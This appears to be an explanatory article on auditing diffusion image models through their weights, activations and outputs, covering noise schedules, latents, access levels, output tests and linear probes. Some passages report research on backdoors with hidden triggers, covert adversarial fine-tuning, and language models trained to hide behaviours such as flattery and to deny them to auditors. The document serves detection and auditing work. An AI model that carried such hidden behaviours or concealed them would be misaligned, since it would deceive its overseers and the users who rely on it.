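# Auditing the Internal Representations of Diffusion Models

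## How diffusion models generate images and which internal states can be read

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates images, and sometimes other kinds of data, by starting with random values and removing noise over a series of steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used families of text-to-image models, work this way, and *DiTailed* (2026) lists video and 3D generation among the method's other uses. A diffusion model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every picture. Running the model also produces activations, which are hidden values that depend on the weights and on the particular prompt and noise (Schaerf, 2025, *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*).

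Auditing a diffusion model means checking it for properties that its images may reveal only by chance or not at all. For example, someone may have planted a backdoor during training that makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input, or the model may be able to reproduce a private photograph from its training data. An auditor can learn a good deal by entering prompts and looking at the results. In a white-box audit, the auditor also reads the model's weights and activations. How the model works determines what the auditor can read and at what point in the process.

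### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training relies on a process that itself involves no learning: take a clean image, $x_0$, and mix it with random noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to get high-quality pictures out of this approach. In their formulation the noisy image at timestep $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

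Here $e$ is the noise, drawn separately for every pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The developer fixes $a_t$ in advance for each timestep, at a value between 0 and 1. The image is almost clean when $a_t$ is close to 1 and almost pure noise when it is close to 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps, and in their schedule $a_t$ falls to about 0.00004 by the last one, so less than one per cent of the original pixel value remains.

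The formula gives the noised image at any timestep without going through the earlier ones, which saves compute during training. An auditor can also use it to test a picture that the model did not generate, by adding a chosen amount of noise, running the model once, and measuring how well it removes the noise.

The part of the model that does the work is the denoising network. It receives the noisy image and the timestep and returns a guess at the noise, $e_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training minimises the average squared error of that guess:

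$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert e - e_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Each training step picks an image, a random timestep and random noise, then mixes the noise into the image in an amount set by the timestep. It compares the network's prediction of the noise with the actual noise and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A single network handles all the timesteps, so the same weights do different jobs when the image is nearly pure noise and when it is nearly finished.

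A guess at the noise is also a guess at the picture. Rearranging the first equation, with the predicted noise in place of the real noise, gives an estimate of the clean image at any step:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

For example, a fairly bright pixel might have $x_0 = 0.8$ on the scale Ho and colleagues use, which runs from −1 to 1. If $a_t = 0.25$ and $e = -0.5$, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.5), or about −0.03, so the pixel no longer looks bright. If the network then predicts noise of −0.4 instead of the true −0.5, the clean estimate is (−0.033 + 0.346) / 0.5, or about 0.63.

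The network's noise prediction is off by 0.1, but the pixel estimate is off by 0.17 because the formula multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $\sqrt{1-a_t}/\sqrt{a_t}$, which is 1.73 here. At $a_t = 0.01$ the factor is about 10, so the same 0.1 error would put the estimate off by about half of the pixel's range.

Early estimates of the clean image also have a limitation that better training cannot remove. Many different clean images could lie behind the same very noisy one, and Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that even an ideal network can only return their average. Averaging many images produces a blur, so an auditor who looks at an early estimate should expect to see a rough layout and little else.

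Generation runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise. Lai and colleagues describe it as alternating between estimating the clean image and using that estimate to move to a slightly less noisy version, often with a little fresh noise added. Large features settle first and fine details last. The original model of Ho and colleagues ran its network 1,000 times per image. Current practice uses far fewer steps. For example, *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) studies Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 28 steps.

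Many newer models add noise differently. Stable Diffusion 3 mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,e$, and its network learns to predict the velocity $v = e - x_0$, the direction from image to noise (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). According to *Asymmetric Flow Models* (2026), velocity prediction is now common in models that work on compressed images.

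An auditor can still run a test designed for noise predictions on a velocity model by converting the model's output. The clean estimate is $z_t - t\,v$ and the noise estimate is $z_t + (1-t)\,v$. *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) gives the general rule for converting between prediction types. The test's thresholds may need resetting, because the conversions differ in numerical stability, as *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) notes. That paper also reverses the time direction, with $t = 1$ for the clean image, so it is worth checking what "early" means before comparing results. In what follows, early steps are the noisy ones.

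### The parts of a text-to-image system

The text encoder, a language model, first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder produces 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Esser and colleagues use pretrained encoders and keep their weights frozen while training the rest of the system, so an auditor can compare the encoder with the public original separately from the rest.

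Most systems also contain an image compressor, because removing noise from full-size pixels is slow. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an estimate that an early model needed about five days on a high-end graphics processor to produce 50,000 images. It proposes first training an encoder that shrinks an image and a decoder that restores it, then training the diffusion model on the shrunken images. If the encoder reduces each side by a factor of eight, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. With four numbers per cell, the grid has 16,384 values instead of the original 786,432. The equations above stay the same, except that $x$ now stands for the compressed image, and the decoder runs once, at the end. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) deals with models that have no compressor and denoise pixels directly.

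The denoising network comes in two main designs. Early systems, including the first Stable Diffusion models, used a U-Net, which passes the image through coarser and coarser layers and then expands it, with shortcut connections that carry detail from the first half to the second. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers instead (*ResDiT*, 2025). A transformer cuts the compressed image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. A 64 × 64 grid cut into patches of 2 × 2 cells gives 1,024 patches. The design determines where an auditor can look. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, so a method that depends on the U-Net's narrow middle layer has no obvious counterpart in newer models.

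Text reaches the image through attention. In the U-Net of Rombach and colleagues this happens in cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the activations at each image position, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors, and $d$ is the dimension of a query. Each position scores every token by taking the dot product of its query and the token's key. The softmax function turns the scaled scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. If a position's scaled scores for "red", "fox" and "snow" are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

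These weights are among the easiest internal states to look at. The weights for "fox" at every position form a coarse heat map of where that word affects the image. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) calls this a soft alignment between the prompt and regions of the image. Each layer produces a separate map at each step, and a single heat map is usually an average over many of them.

Stable Diffusion 3 dropped one-way cross-attention. Esser and colleagues join the text and image tokens into a single sequence, with separate weights for each type, and let all tokens attend to one another. Information flows in both directions, so the text representation changes from block to block and from step to step. An auditor can still extract the part of the attention matrix that links image positions to words. But each image position's attention weights over the words no longer add up to one, because some of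 the total goes to image patches, so attention weights from the two designs are not directly comparable.

### Guidance and fine-tuning

A model that simply denoises with the prompt as an extra input tends to follow the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they occasionally replace the condition with an empty one (the usual rate is about one time in ten), so that the same network also learns to denoise with no prompt. At generation time the network makes a conditional prediction, with the prompt, and an unconditional prediction, without it. The sampler combines them:

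$$e_{\text{guided}} = e_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(e_{\text{cond}} - e_{\text{uncond}})$$

When the weight $\omega$ is 0, the prompt has no effect, and when it is 1, the result is the plain conditional prediction. Above 1, the sampler goes past the conditional prediction, which improves the match to the prompt and usually reduces variety. For the earlier pixel, suppose the network predicts −0.4 with the prompt and −0.3 without it. At $\omega = 3$ the guided prediction is −0.6, and the clean estimate moves from 0.63 to 0.97. Ho and Salimans define their weight as one less than the $\omega$ used here, so a reported guidance weight of 2 can mean either $\omega = 2$ or $\omega = 3$.

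With guidance, the model makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without. An auditor can use the difference between them to measure directly how strongly the prompt is moving the picture at that step. Each step also has two sets of activations, so a result is hard to reproduce unless the auditor records which set it came from.

Few people train an image model from nothing. Most adapt an existing one, the base model, and a popular way to do so is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. The method freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a layer with weight matrix $\theta_0$ and input $x$, the output becomes

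$$y = \theta_0 x + BAx$$

where $A$ maps the input down to a short list of $r$ numbers and $B$ maps it back up. For a matrix of 1,536 × 1,536 and $r = 16$, the two small matrices together hold 49,152 numbers, about two per cent of the 2.4 million in the original. People share such add-ons as small separate files. They can also merge them: *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the standard step of computing $\theta = \theta_0 + BA$ and shipping the sum. Someone who receives only $\theta$ sees an ordinary weight matrix. Someone who also has $\theta_0$ can subtract it and recover exactly what the fine-tuning changed.

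### Four things called "latent"

Papers on diffusion models use the word "latent" for several different objects. An auditor needs to know which one is meant, because the objects contain different information and require different access. Schaerf distinguishes four of them.

| Object | What it is | What an auditor can record |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The random values from which generation begins | The noise itself, or the seed that produces it, in order to repeat a generation |
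| Compressed noisy image | The version of the picture that passes from one step to the next | Its value at every step, the noise prediction, and the clean estimate in compressed or decoded form |
| Activations | Hidden values inside the denoising network during one step | The output of any layer at any step, including attention weights |
| Text embedding | The text encoder's output | One vector per token, available before denoising starts |

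The starting noise contains no information about the training data, but it affects the image. In Schaerf's tests, it mainly affected composition. Auditors record the noise so they can reuse it while changing one word of the prompt or one layer of the model, and then attribute any difference in the image to that change.

Most engineers use "the latent" to mean the compressed noisy image, and the term is clearest when reserved for that. Schaerf compares decoding the latent to unpacking a JPEG file. It is still a picture, laid out in space, but in a more compact code. Standard samplers carry only the latent forward. They discard the activations after each step, so the next step works only from the new latent, the timestep and the prompt.

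Activations carry more information than the clean estimate and are much larger. Decoding the clean estimate shows the network's current prediction of the image, while activations show the computation behind that prediction. Esser and colleagues set the length of each activation vector at 64 times the number of blocks, so a 24-block model has vectors of 1,536 numbers. With 1,024 patches and 28 steps, saving the output of every block for a single picture requires storing about a billion numbers. Auditors therefore read only a sample of the activations. For example, Yamamoto and colleagues read three of the 24 blocks, at steps 6, 13 and 21. Activations are also hard to interpret, partly because no single layer determines the whole picture. Most methods need a further tool, such as a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to read one property) or a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation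 as a combination of a few learned features.

The text embedding stays fixed throughout generation, though in models like Stable Diffusion 3 the denoising network transforms it internally. The embedding shows how the system has encoded the request, but not how the denoising network will use it.

### Levels of access

What an auditor can find depends first on how much access they have to the model. Most of the research falls into four levels of access, each of which includes the ones before it.

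- Outputs only. The auditor sends prompts and receives finished pictures, as any customer of a hosted service does. Sometimes the service also lets the user fix the random seed.
- Intermediate predictions. The auditor can also see the latent and the noise prediction at each step, or submit a noisy image and get a prediction back. Any test based on the training loss or on the guidance difference becomes possible, and the auditor need not know how the network is built.
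- Full weights. The auditor can run the model privately, record every activation, and change values to see what happens. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, offer an open-source toolkit for this kind of work, with recording points in the text encoder, the blocks and attention heads of the U-Net, the latents and the decoder.
- Full weights plus the base model. The auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other, or run both models on the same prompt and noise and compare their activations. Prakash and colleagues include a case of this kind, in which they train a small network to translate the activations of a LoRA-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 into those of its base.

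The developer's release policy determines how much access outsiders have to a model's internal states. Anyone can download and fine-tune Ideogram 4.0, which came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*. The models that ranked above it at the time, from OpenAI and Google, were closed. Open models have since narrowed the gap. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen Image 2.1 in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* reports that it scored 60.2 on Alibaba's own benchmark, against 59.8 for Google's Nano Banana 2.0 and 67 for OpenAI's best entry. Independent researchers can therefore do white-box audits of models close to the frontier, but they still need the developer's cooperation to audit the strongest ones.

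Open weights do not guarantee the fourth level either. A fine-tuned model may come with no information, or false information, about its base model. The auditor must then identify the base model before making any comparison.

### How detection results are stated

Most detection methods score each case (a model, prompt or image) and flag those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of real cases flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

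An auditor has to choose one threshold, though, and a detector with a high AUROC may still catch few real cases when the false positive rate has to be very low. When real cases are rare, most alarms can also be false. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models on a sharing site contain a backdoor, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 50 clean ones, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false.

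## What tests on prompts and images can miss

Most safety tests of image models need only the lowest level of access. The tester collects prompts, generates one or more images from each, runs a classifier over the images and reports the share flagged. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,432 prompts covering 14 kinds of risky content, from pornography to trademarked logos. The researchers generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if their classifier flagged either image. By this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 fails on an average of 79% of prompts and Stable Diffusion 3 on an average of 92%.

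A test's score depends on how its prompts are chosen and how failures are counted. Zhang and colleagues tried their prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and dropped those that did not produce the intended content, which probably raises those two models' scores. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) generates ten images per prompt, 82,880 in all, and scores each prompt by the share of its images that a moderation classifier flags. A prompt that yields a risky image 30% of the time would score 0.3 on average by this method, but would have a 51% chance of failing under the two-image rule, which counts a prompt as a failure if either image is risky.

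The score describes the images in the test. To draw a conclusion about the model, the tester has to make three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the test included the prompts that matter, that the classifier can recognise the property of interest, and that a model which never produced something in the test cannot produce it.

### Prompts and seeds that nobody tries

Suppose that a behaviour appears on a fraction $p$ of prompts, and that a tester draws $n$ prompts at random. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

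$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure appears on one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million prompts. If 10,000 prompts produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million prompts a day would have 300 daily failures.

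A company could generate three million images, at least with a small model. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff et al., 2026) reports using about 142 GPU-hours per million images, mostly with models of 1.2 billion parameters, so three million would take about 430. Checking the results is harder. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless images would raise about 30,000 false alarms, and the tester would have to find the three or so real cases among them.

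Tests can also miss harmful images because the output depends on the starting noise, so the same prompt can give a harmless image with one seed and a harmful image with another. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts from a mostly hostile test set with 16 seeds each. They found that 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% did so for some seeds, and 2% did so every time. If a prompt produces an unsafe image for one seed in 16, a test that generates two images has a 12% chance of finding one, and a test that generates ten has a 48% chance.

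Sampling a language model repeatedly can reveal harmful answers that a test with one answer per request misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When the models answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

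Testers usually choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, and the choice of prompts can matter more than the number. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image model on datasets in which between 0% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, every version produced unsafe images between 0.5% and 1.5% of the time, with no clear trend. On 9,000 hostile prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the cleanest dataset to 29.2% for the most contaminated one. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have rated the models about the same. But testers need to know what to look for and be free to ask for it, so they can't target unknown trigger words in shared models or content that is illegal for them to generate.

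Forecasting partly solves the sampling problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability $p$ of a bad output for each test prompt, even when $p$ is tiny, and converts it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it. Using 900 prompts, they forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten.

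The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so it cannot account for a trigger that a hostile developer has chosen. Jones and colleagues read the probability of a particular output directly from the language model in most of their experiments, but someone testing an image model would have to estimate that probability by generating many images per prompt.

### Properties the classifier does not detect

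Classifiers give different results even for familiar kinds of unsafe content. Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers on images from the model they had trained without unsafe pictures, and the share flagged as unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. However, all four ranked the models trained on the largest datasets in the same order. Comparing two models with the same classifier is therefore safer than relying on a single rate.

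Zhang and colleagues found that existing detectors could not recognise all 14 of their categories, so they built one that reaches 91.8% accuracy. For each prompt, they give it a written description of the risky element to look for. An auditor searching for behaviour nobody anticipated cannot supply such a description.

Some defects are also invisible to people. Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 so that its images looked normal but misled an image classifier. They made ten versions, each aimed at one class of object, and generated 100 images per class. The classifier's accuracy on the target class fell from 0.90 to 0.03 for the tench, a freshwater fish, and from 0.98 to 0.28 for the English springer, a breed of dog. It fell by between 0.06 and 0.22 in seven other versions, and only from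 1.00 to 0.98 for the French horn.

A person looking at the tench images would see fish, and the images contain nothing that a classifier for nudity or violence is meant to flag. However, the effects were measured with the same classifier that was misled, so a tester who used it and checked each class separately would have found the largest effects. Beerens and Higham report no results for other classifiers.

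A tester with the original model could have found more. Beerens and Higham compared each tampered model's images with the original's using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of an image-recognition network. For each of the ten classes, the model aimed at that class produced the images furthest from the original's. For tench images, the model aimed at tench had a distance of 90, while the other nine had distances of 48 or less. FID normally uses a network of the same design as the misled classifier, so it may be unusually sensitive to this kind of tampering.

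Beerens and Higham show that normal-looking images are weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model. They did not test any detector that reads activations, so their results do not show whether an internal audit would do better.

### Abilities that do not show in the images

Developers sometimes edit a model so that it stops generating a particular object, style or kind of content. If a later test finds none of it, the model may have lost the ability to generate it, or may still have the ability but not use it on the tested prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction, but ordinary prompts can give the same result in both cases. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) warns that a concept's absence from the images does not prove that it was removed from the model, and suppressed content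 can return.

Even without deliberate suppression, a test result applies only to the exact weights tested. Friedrich and colleagues took the model they had trained without unsafe images and fine-tuned it on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which their four classifiers rated safe. The rate of unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its images more realistic, which raises the rate regardless of what the new pictures contain. An auditor who tested the model only before fine-tuning would have underestimated the risk of the version people later used.

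### The case for output tests

Output tests don't require a model's weights, so outsiders can run them on a closed model. The same test works on a U-Net, a transformer or any later design. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this kind of access. AI systems are easy to query repeatedly, and the results reflect how they behave in practice.

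Output tests also measure the harm itself. Friedrich and colleagues' cleanest model would have passed an inspection of its training data, yet 16.6% of its test images were unsafe. To look for an internal cause, they computed the direction of the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts in the text encoder's output, then removed it during generation. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before the removal and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. An auditor who measured this direction without testing the images could have mistaken it for the source of the problem.

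An output test can give the most direct evidence that a model has copied an image. Diffusion models can memorise details of their training images and reproduce them, as *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes. An auditor who has the training image can compare it with the generated one, and a close enough match shows copying even if the auditor doesn't know how the model stored the image. Finding no match proves less, because another prompt or seed might produce one.

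Experiments on other kinds of AI suggest that a skilled auditor can learn a lot from queries alone. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had GPT-6 Astra audit each model three times without access to the weights, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the weights of two unflawed networks barely improved its descriptions of them, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without. But these models had only 25 inputs, and the flaws were not rare, since those that affected a subgroup covered 6% to 13% of patients. It is much harder to find a flaw that only one prompt in a million triggers.

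Language models are closer to image models in size and complexity. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to them when asked. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best output-only tool, which used a second AI model to write varied prompts. No tool that read or changed activations did as well, and sparse autoencoders added little, though internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit.

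### What an internal audit has to add

An internal audit takes more resources than an output test, because the auditor needs the weights, the expertise to interpret activations and often a separately trained tool such as a sparse autoencoder. To justify those resources, the audit should find problems that an equally well-funded output test would miss, or find the same problems with much less work. Access to a model's inner workings could make this possible. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that such access lets auditors attack the model more strongly, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it.

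Angell and colleagues use internal access to reduce the sampling needed to estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers. They change the model's activations to make such answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original counts for one hundredth. The estimates match those from ordinary sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method helps measure rare outputs on a known prompt, but it does not find unknown prompts. It would also be hard to apply directly to diffusion models, which do not readily give the exact probability of an image.

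Some internal checks save time without providing new information. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a safety classifier that reads the estimate of the clean latent partway through denoising. It is nearly as accurate as a classifier that checks the finished image, and it saves at least half the denoising steps on the requests it stops. That is useful to a company running an image service, but an auditor who can wait for the finished image gains little from it.

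A fair trial of an internal method would therefore compare it with a strong output test on the same models, with the same budget, false positive rate and background information. If the internal method uses the base model, the output test should use it too, as in the FID comparison. The auditor should also change the suspicious activations and check whether the images change, because a pattern can separate safe from unsafe prompts without measurably affecting what the model generates, as the direction in the text encoder did.

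## Why the latent spaces are hard to interpret, and what linear probes find in them

A white-box auditor first has to decide which internal values to read. This choice was simpler for generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN turns one vector into an image in a single pass, and *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) gives the usual length of that vector as about 512 numbers. Because the vector determines the image, researchers could search a single space for useful directions. Moving the vector along one of them might make a face smile without changing the rest of the image.

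A diffusion model spreads its representation of a picture across many vectors. A network with 24 blocks that runs for 28 steps produces 672 sets of block outputs for one picture, and each set contains a separate vector for every patch. Simple methods can find interpretable structure in these vectors, but only if the auditor chooses the right ones and compares vectors taken under matching conditions.

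### No single layer determines the picture

The starting noise seems to be the closest match to a GAN's latent vector, because it determines the image for a given prompt if the sampler adds no fresh noise. But *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that even a path suited to the geometry of the noise crosses regions where several properties of the image change together. Text embeddings have a similar problem. When Schaerf moved from the embedding for a dog towards one for a person riding a horse, the model generated the interior of a room partway through.

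The natural place to look for an interpretable latent space in a U-Net is the bottleneck, the narrow middle layer. The bottleneck contains a lot of information about the subject of the picture, but the shortcut connections carry other information past this layer. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) concludes that the bottleneck activations determine most of the high-level content but don't fully specify the image.

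Schaerf tested every layer by generating two images in parallel and copying one layer's activations from the first into the second at each step. Some layers controlled the structure of the image, others its content, and others its colours and surface detail. Their location varied between models, with the most important layers late in the first half of the network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, but in the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL. An auditor therefore has to search for the revealing layers again in each new model.

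Less is known about where to look in transformers. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, reviewed 81 studies and found that the vast majority of the models examined were U-Nets. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) proposes that the transformer's counterpart to the U-Net's bottleneck is its middle-to-deep self-attention layers, where image positions exchange information. The evidence includes activation maps from two models; the maps become clearer about three quarters of the way through the network.

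### Timesteps, seeds and positions

A diffusion model uses the same weights at every timestep, so a layer may help place a face in the frame early on and refine the eyelashes later. An activation pattern that means "smiling" late in generation may therefore mean something else earlier. To account for this, researchers usually train a separate probe for each noise level, as in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026). For the network with 24 blocks and 28 steps, searching every block at every step for one property would take 672 probes.

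The random seed also changes the activations, so two prompts run with different seeds will produce activations that differ for reasons unrelated to the prompts' wording. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*, compare prompts only when they share a seed, then average the differences over many seeds. To reduce the variation between timesteps, they add a LoRA that lets the model finish an image in a few steps, and they read the activations only from the first step. This gives steadier readings, but the LoRA modifies the model, so an auditor would have to check that the results also hold for the original.

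Zeng and colleagues used the method to look for gender bias in ten professions. They measured how far the bottleneck activations moved when they removed the gendered words from a description. Their measure was cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For pilots, the neutral description was much closer to the male version than to the female one, and only 1.7% of the images from neutral prompts showed women. For teachers, the two distances were almost equal, and 58% of the images showed women. Across the ten professions, the correlation between the gap in the two distances and the share of women was about −0.86. However, the researchers used a classifier on the images to measure these shares, so an auditor who only wanted to know how often the model generates images of women would not need the activations.

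Information about a picture is also spread over a grid of patches. According to *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, reading only some of the patches may discard information, because each one corresponds to part of the final image. Reading all of them takes a lot of storage. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, estimate that the activations of a single layer for about 3,000 images would take up 183 GB, compared with 0.2 GB if they averaged over patches. But averaging can hide small details, since a logo that covers 4 of 1,024 patches contributes only 0.4% of the average.

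### Artefacts that distort comparisons

Auditors often measure how similar activations are, for example to check whether two images contain the same object. This works only if similar activations represent similar content. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, found that this is often not the case in Stable Diffusion. They took 500 photographs of dogs, cats, pickup trucks and volcanoes, added a little noise, and ran each through three U-Net models with an empty prompt.

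The activations strongly encoded position. In the layers around the bottleneck, a linear probe predicted the row and column a vector came from with over 90% accuracy. Vectors from the corners were also unusually similar, even when they came from different images. To check that image content was not the cause, Loos and Linhardt compared the same parts of each photograph at the edge of the input and away from it. The corners were more similar when they lay at the edge.

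About a quarter of the images also produced abnormally long vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly in two-by-two clusters of positions. The clusters stayed in the same place across layers but moved when the image, timestep or model changed.

Position can mislead an auditor who compares vectors by cosine similarity. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a position part of length 2 and a content part of length 1, and that any two different parts are at right angles. Two vectors from the same position in unrelated images then have a similarity of 0.8, while two vectors with identical content at different positions have a similarity of only 0.2. An auditor who used these scores to search for a copied logo would mostly find vectors from the same position as the logo, whatever their content.

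Long vectors distort distance measurements. On a 16 × 16 grid, four vectors that are ten times as long as the rest account for 61% of the total squared length. The distance between two images could then depend mainly on where the clusters happened to appear.

An auditor can reduce these effects by subtracting the average vector for each position, ignoring the corners and checking vector lengths first. Loos and Linhardt suggest that the long vectors may store information about the whole image, so deleting them is riskier. They did not measure how much the artefacts harm any practical task.

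### Directions in the U-Net bottleneck

Early evidence of readable structure came from image editing. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) showed that adding a suitable vector to the bottleneck activations could make a face smile or look younger without changing the model's weights.

To find the vector for a smile, they trained a small network to propose a change to the bottleneck. They scored each proposal with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. The change in the picture had to match the change in the text from "face" to "smiling face", and they penalized altering the picture more than necessary. Training used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

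They also had to alter the sampler. A common deterministic sampler computes the next latent as

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,e_\theta(x_t,t)$$

A change in the predicted noise pushes the two terms in opposite directions. If $a$ rises from 0.25 to 0.2525 in one step, adding 0.1 to the noise prediction lowers the first term by 0.087 and raises the second by 0.086, so the latent hardly moves. Kwon and colleagues therefore let the edit affect only the clean estimate in the first term. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* later reported that edits also work with the ordinary sampler, though their effect is weaker.

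The vectors behaved much like directions in a GAN. A change learned on one face had the same effect on others, and doubling it made the effect stronger. Subtracting it reversed the effect, although the training had used only additions. Adding the vectors for two attributes produced both. For familiar attributes, one vector averaged over images and timesteps worked almost as well as a separate one for each. Zeng and colleagues found the raw bottleneck activations inconsistent between timesteps. This is compatible with the averaging result, because adding the same vector can have a consistent effect even when the activations it is added to vary.

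Kwon and colleagues worked with models that each generated one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches, and left Stable Diffusion to later research. Their edits seldom changed the overall style or the objects around the main subject. Because they optimised each vector to produce an effect, their results show that the bottleneck can control smiles, but not whether ordinary smiling faces differ from other faces along the same direction. An auditor would need to know this to detect a property such as smiling.

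### How to train and check a linear probe

To train a linear probe, the auditor generates many images, records the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and timestep, and labels each image by hand or with an existing classifier. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ to bring $p$ close to 1 for images with the property and close to 0 for the others. The diffusion model does not change. Because the probe is so simple, high accuracy suggests that the diffusion model already encodes the property in a form that is easy to extract.

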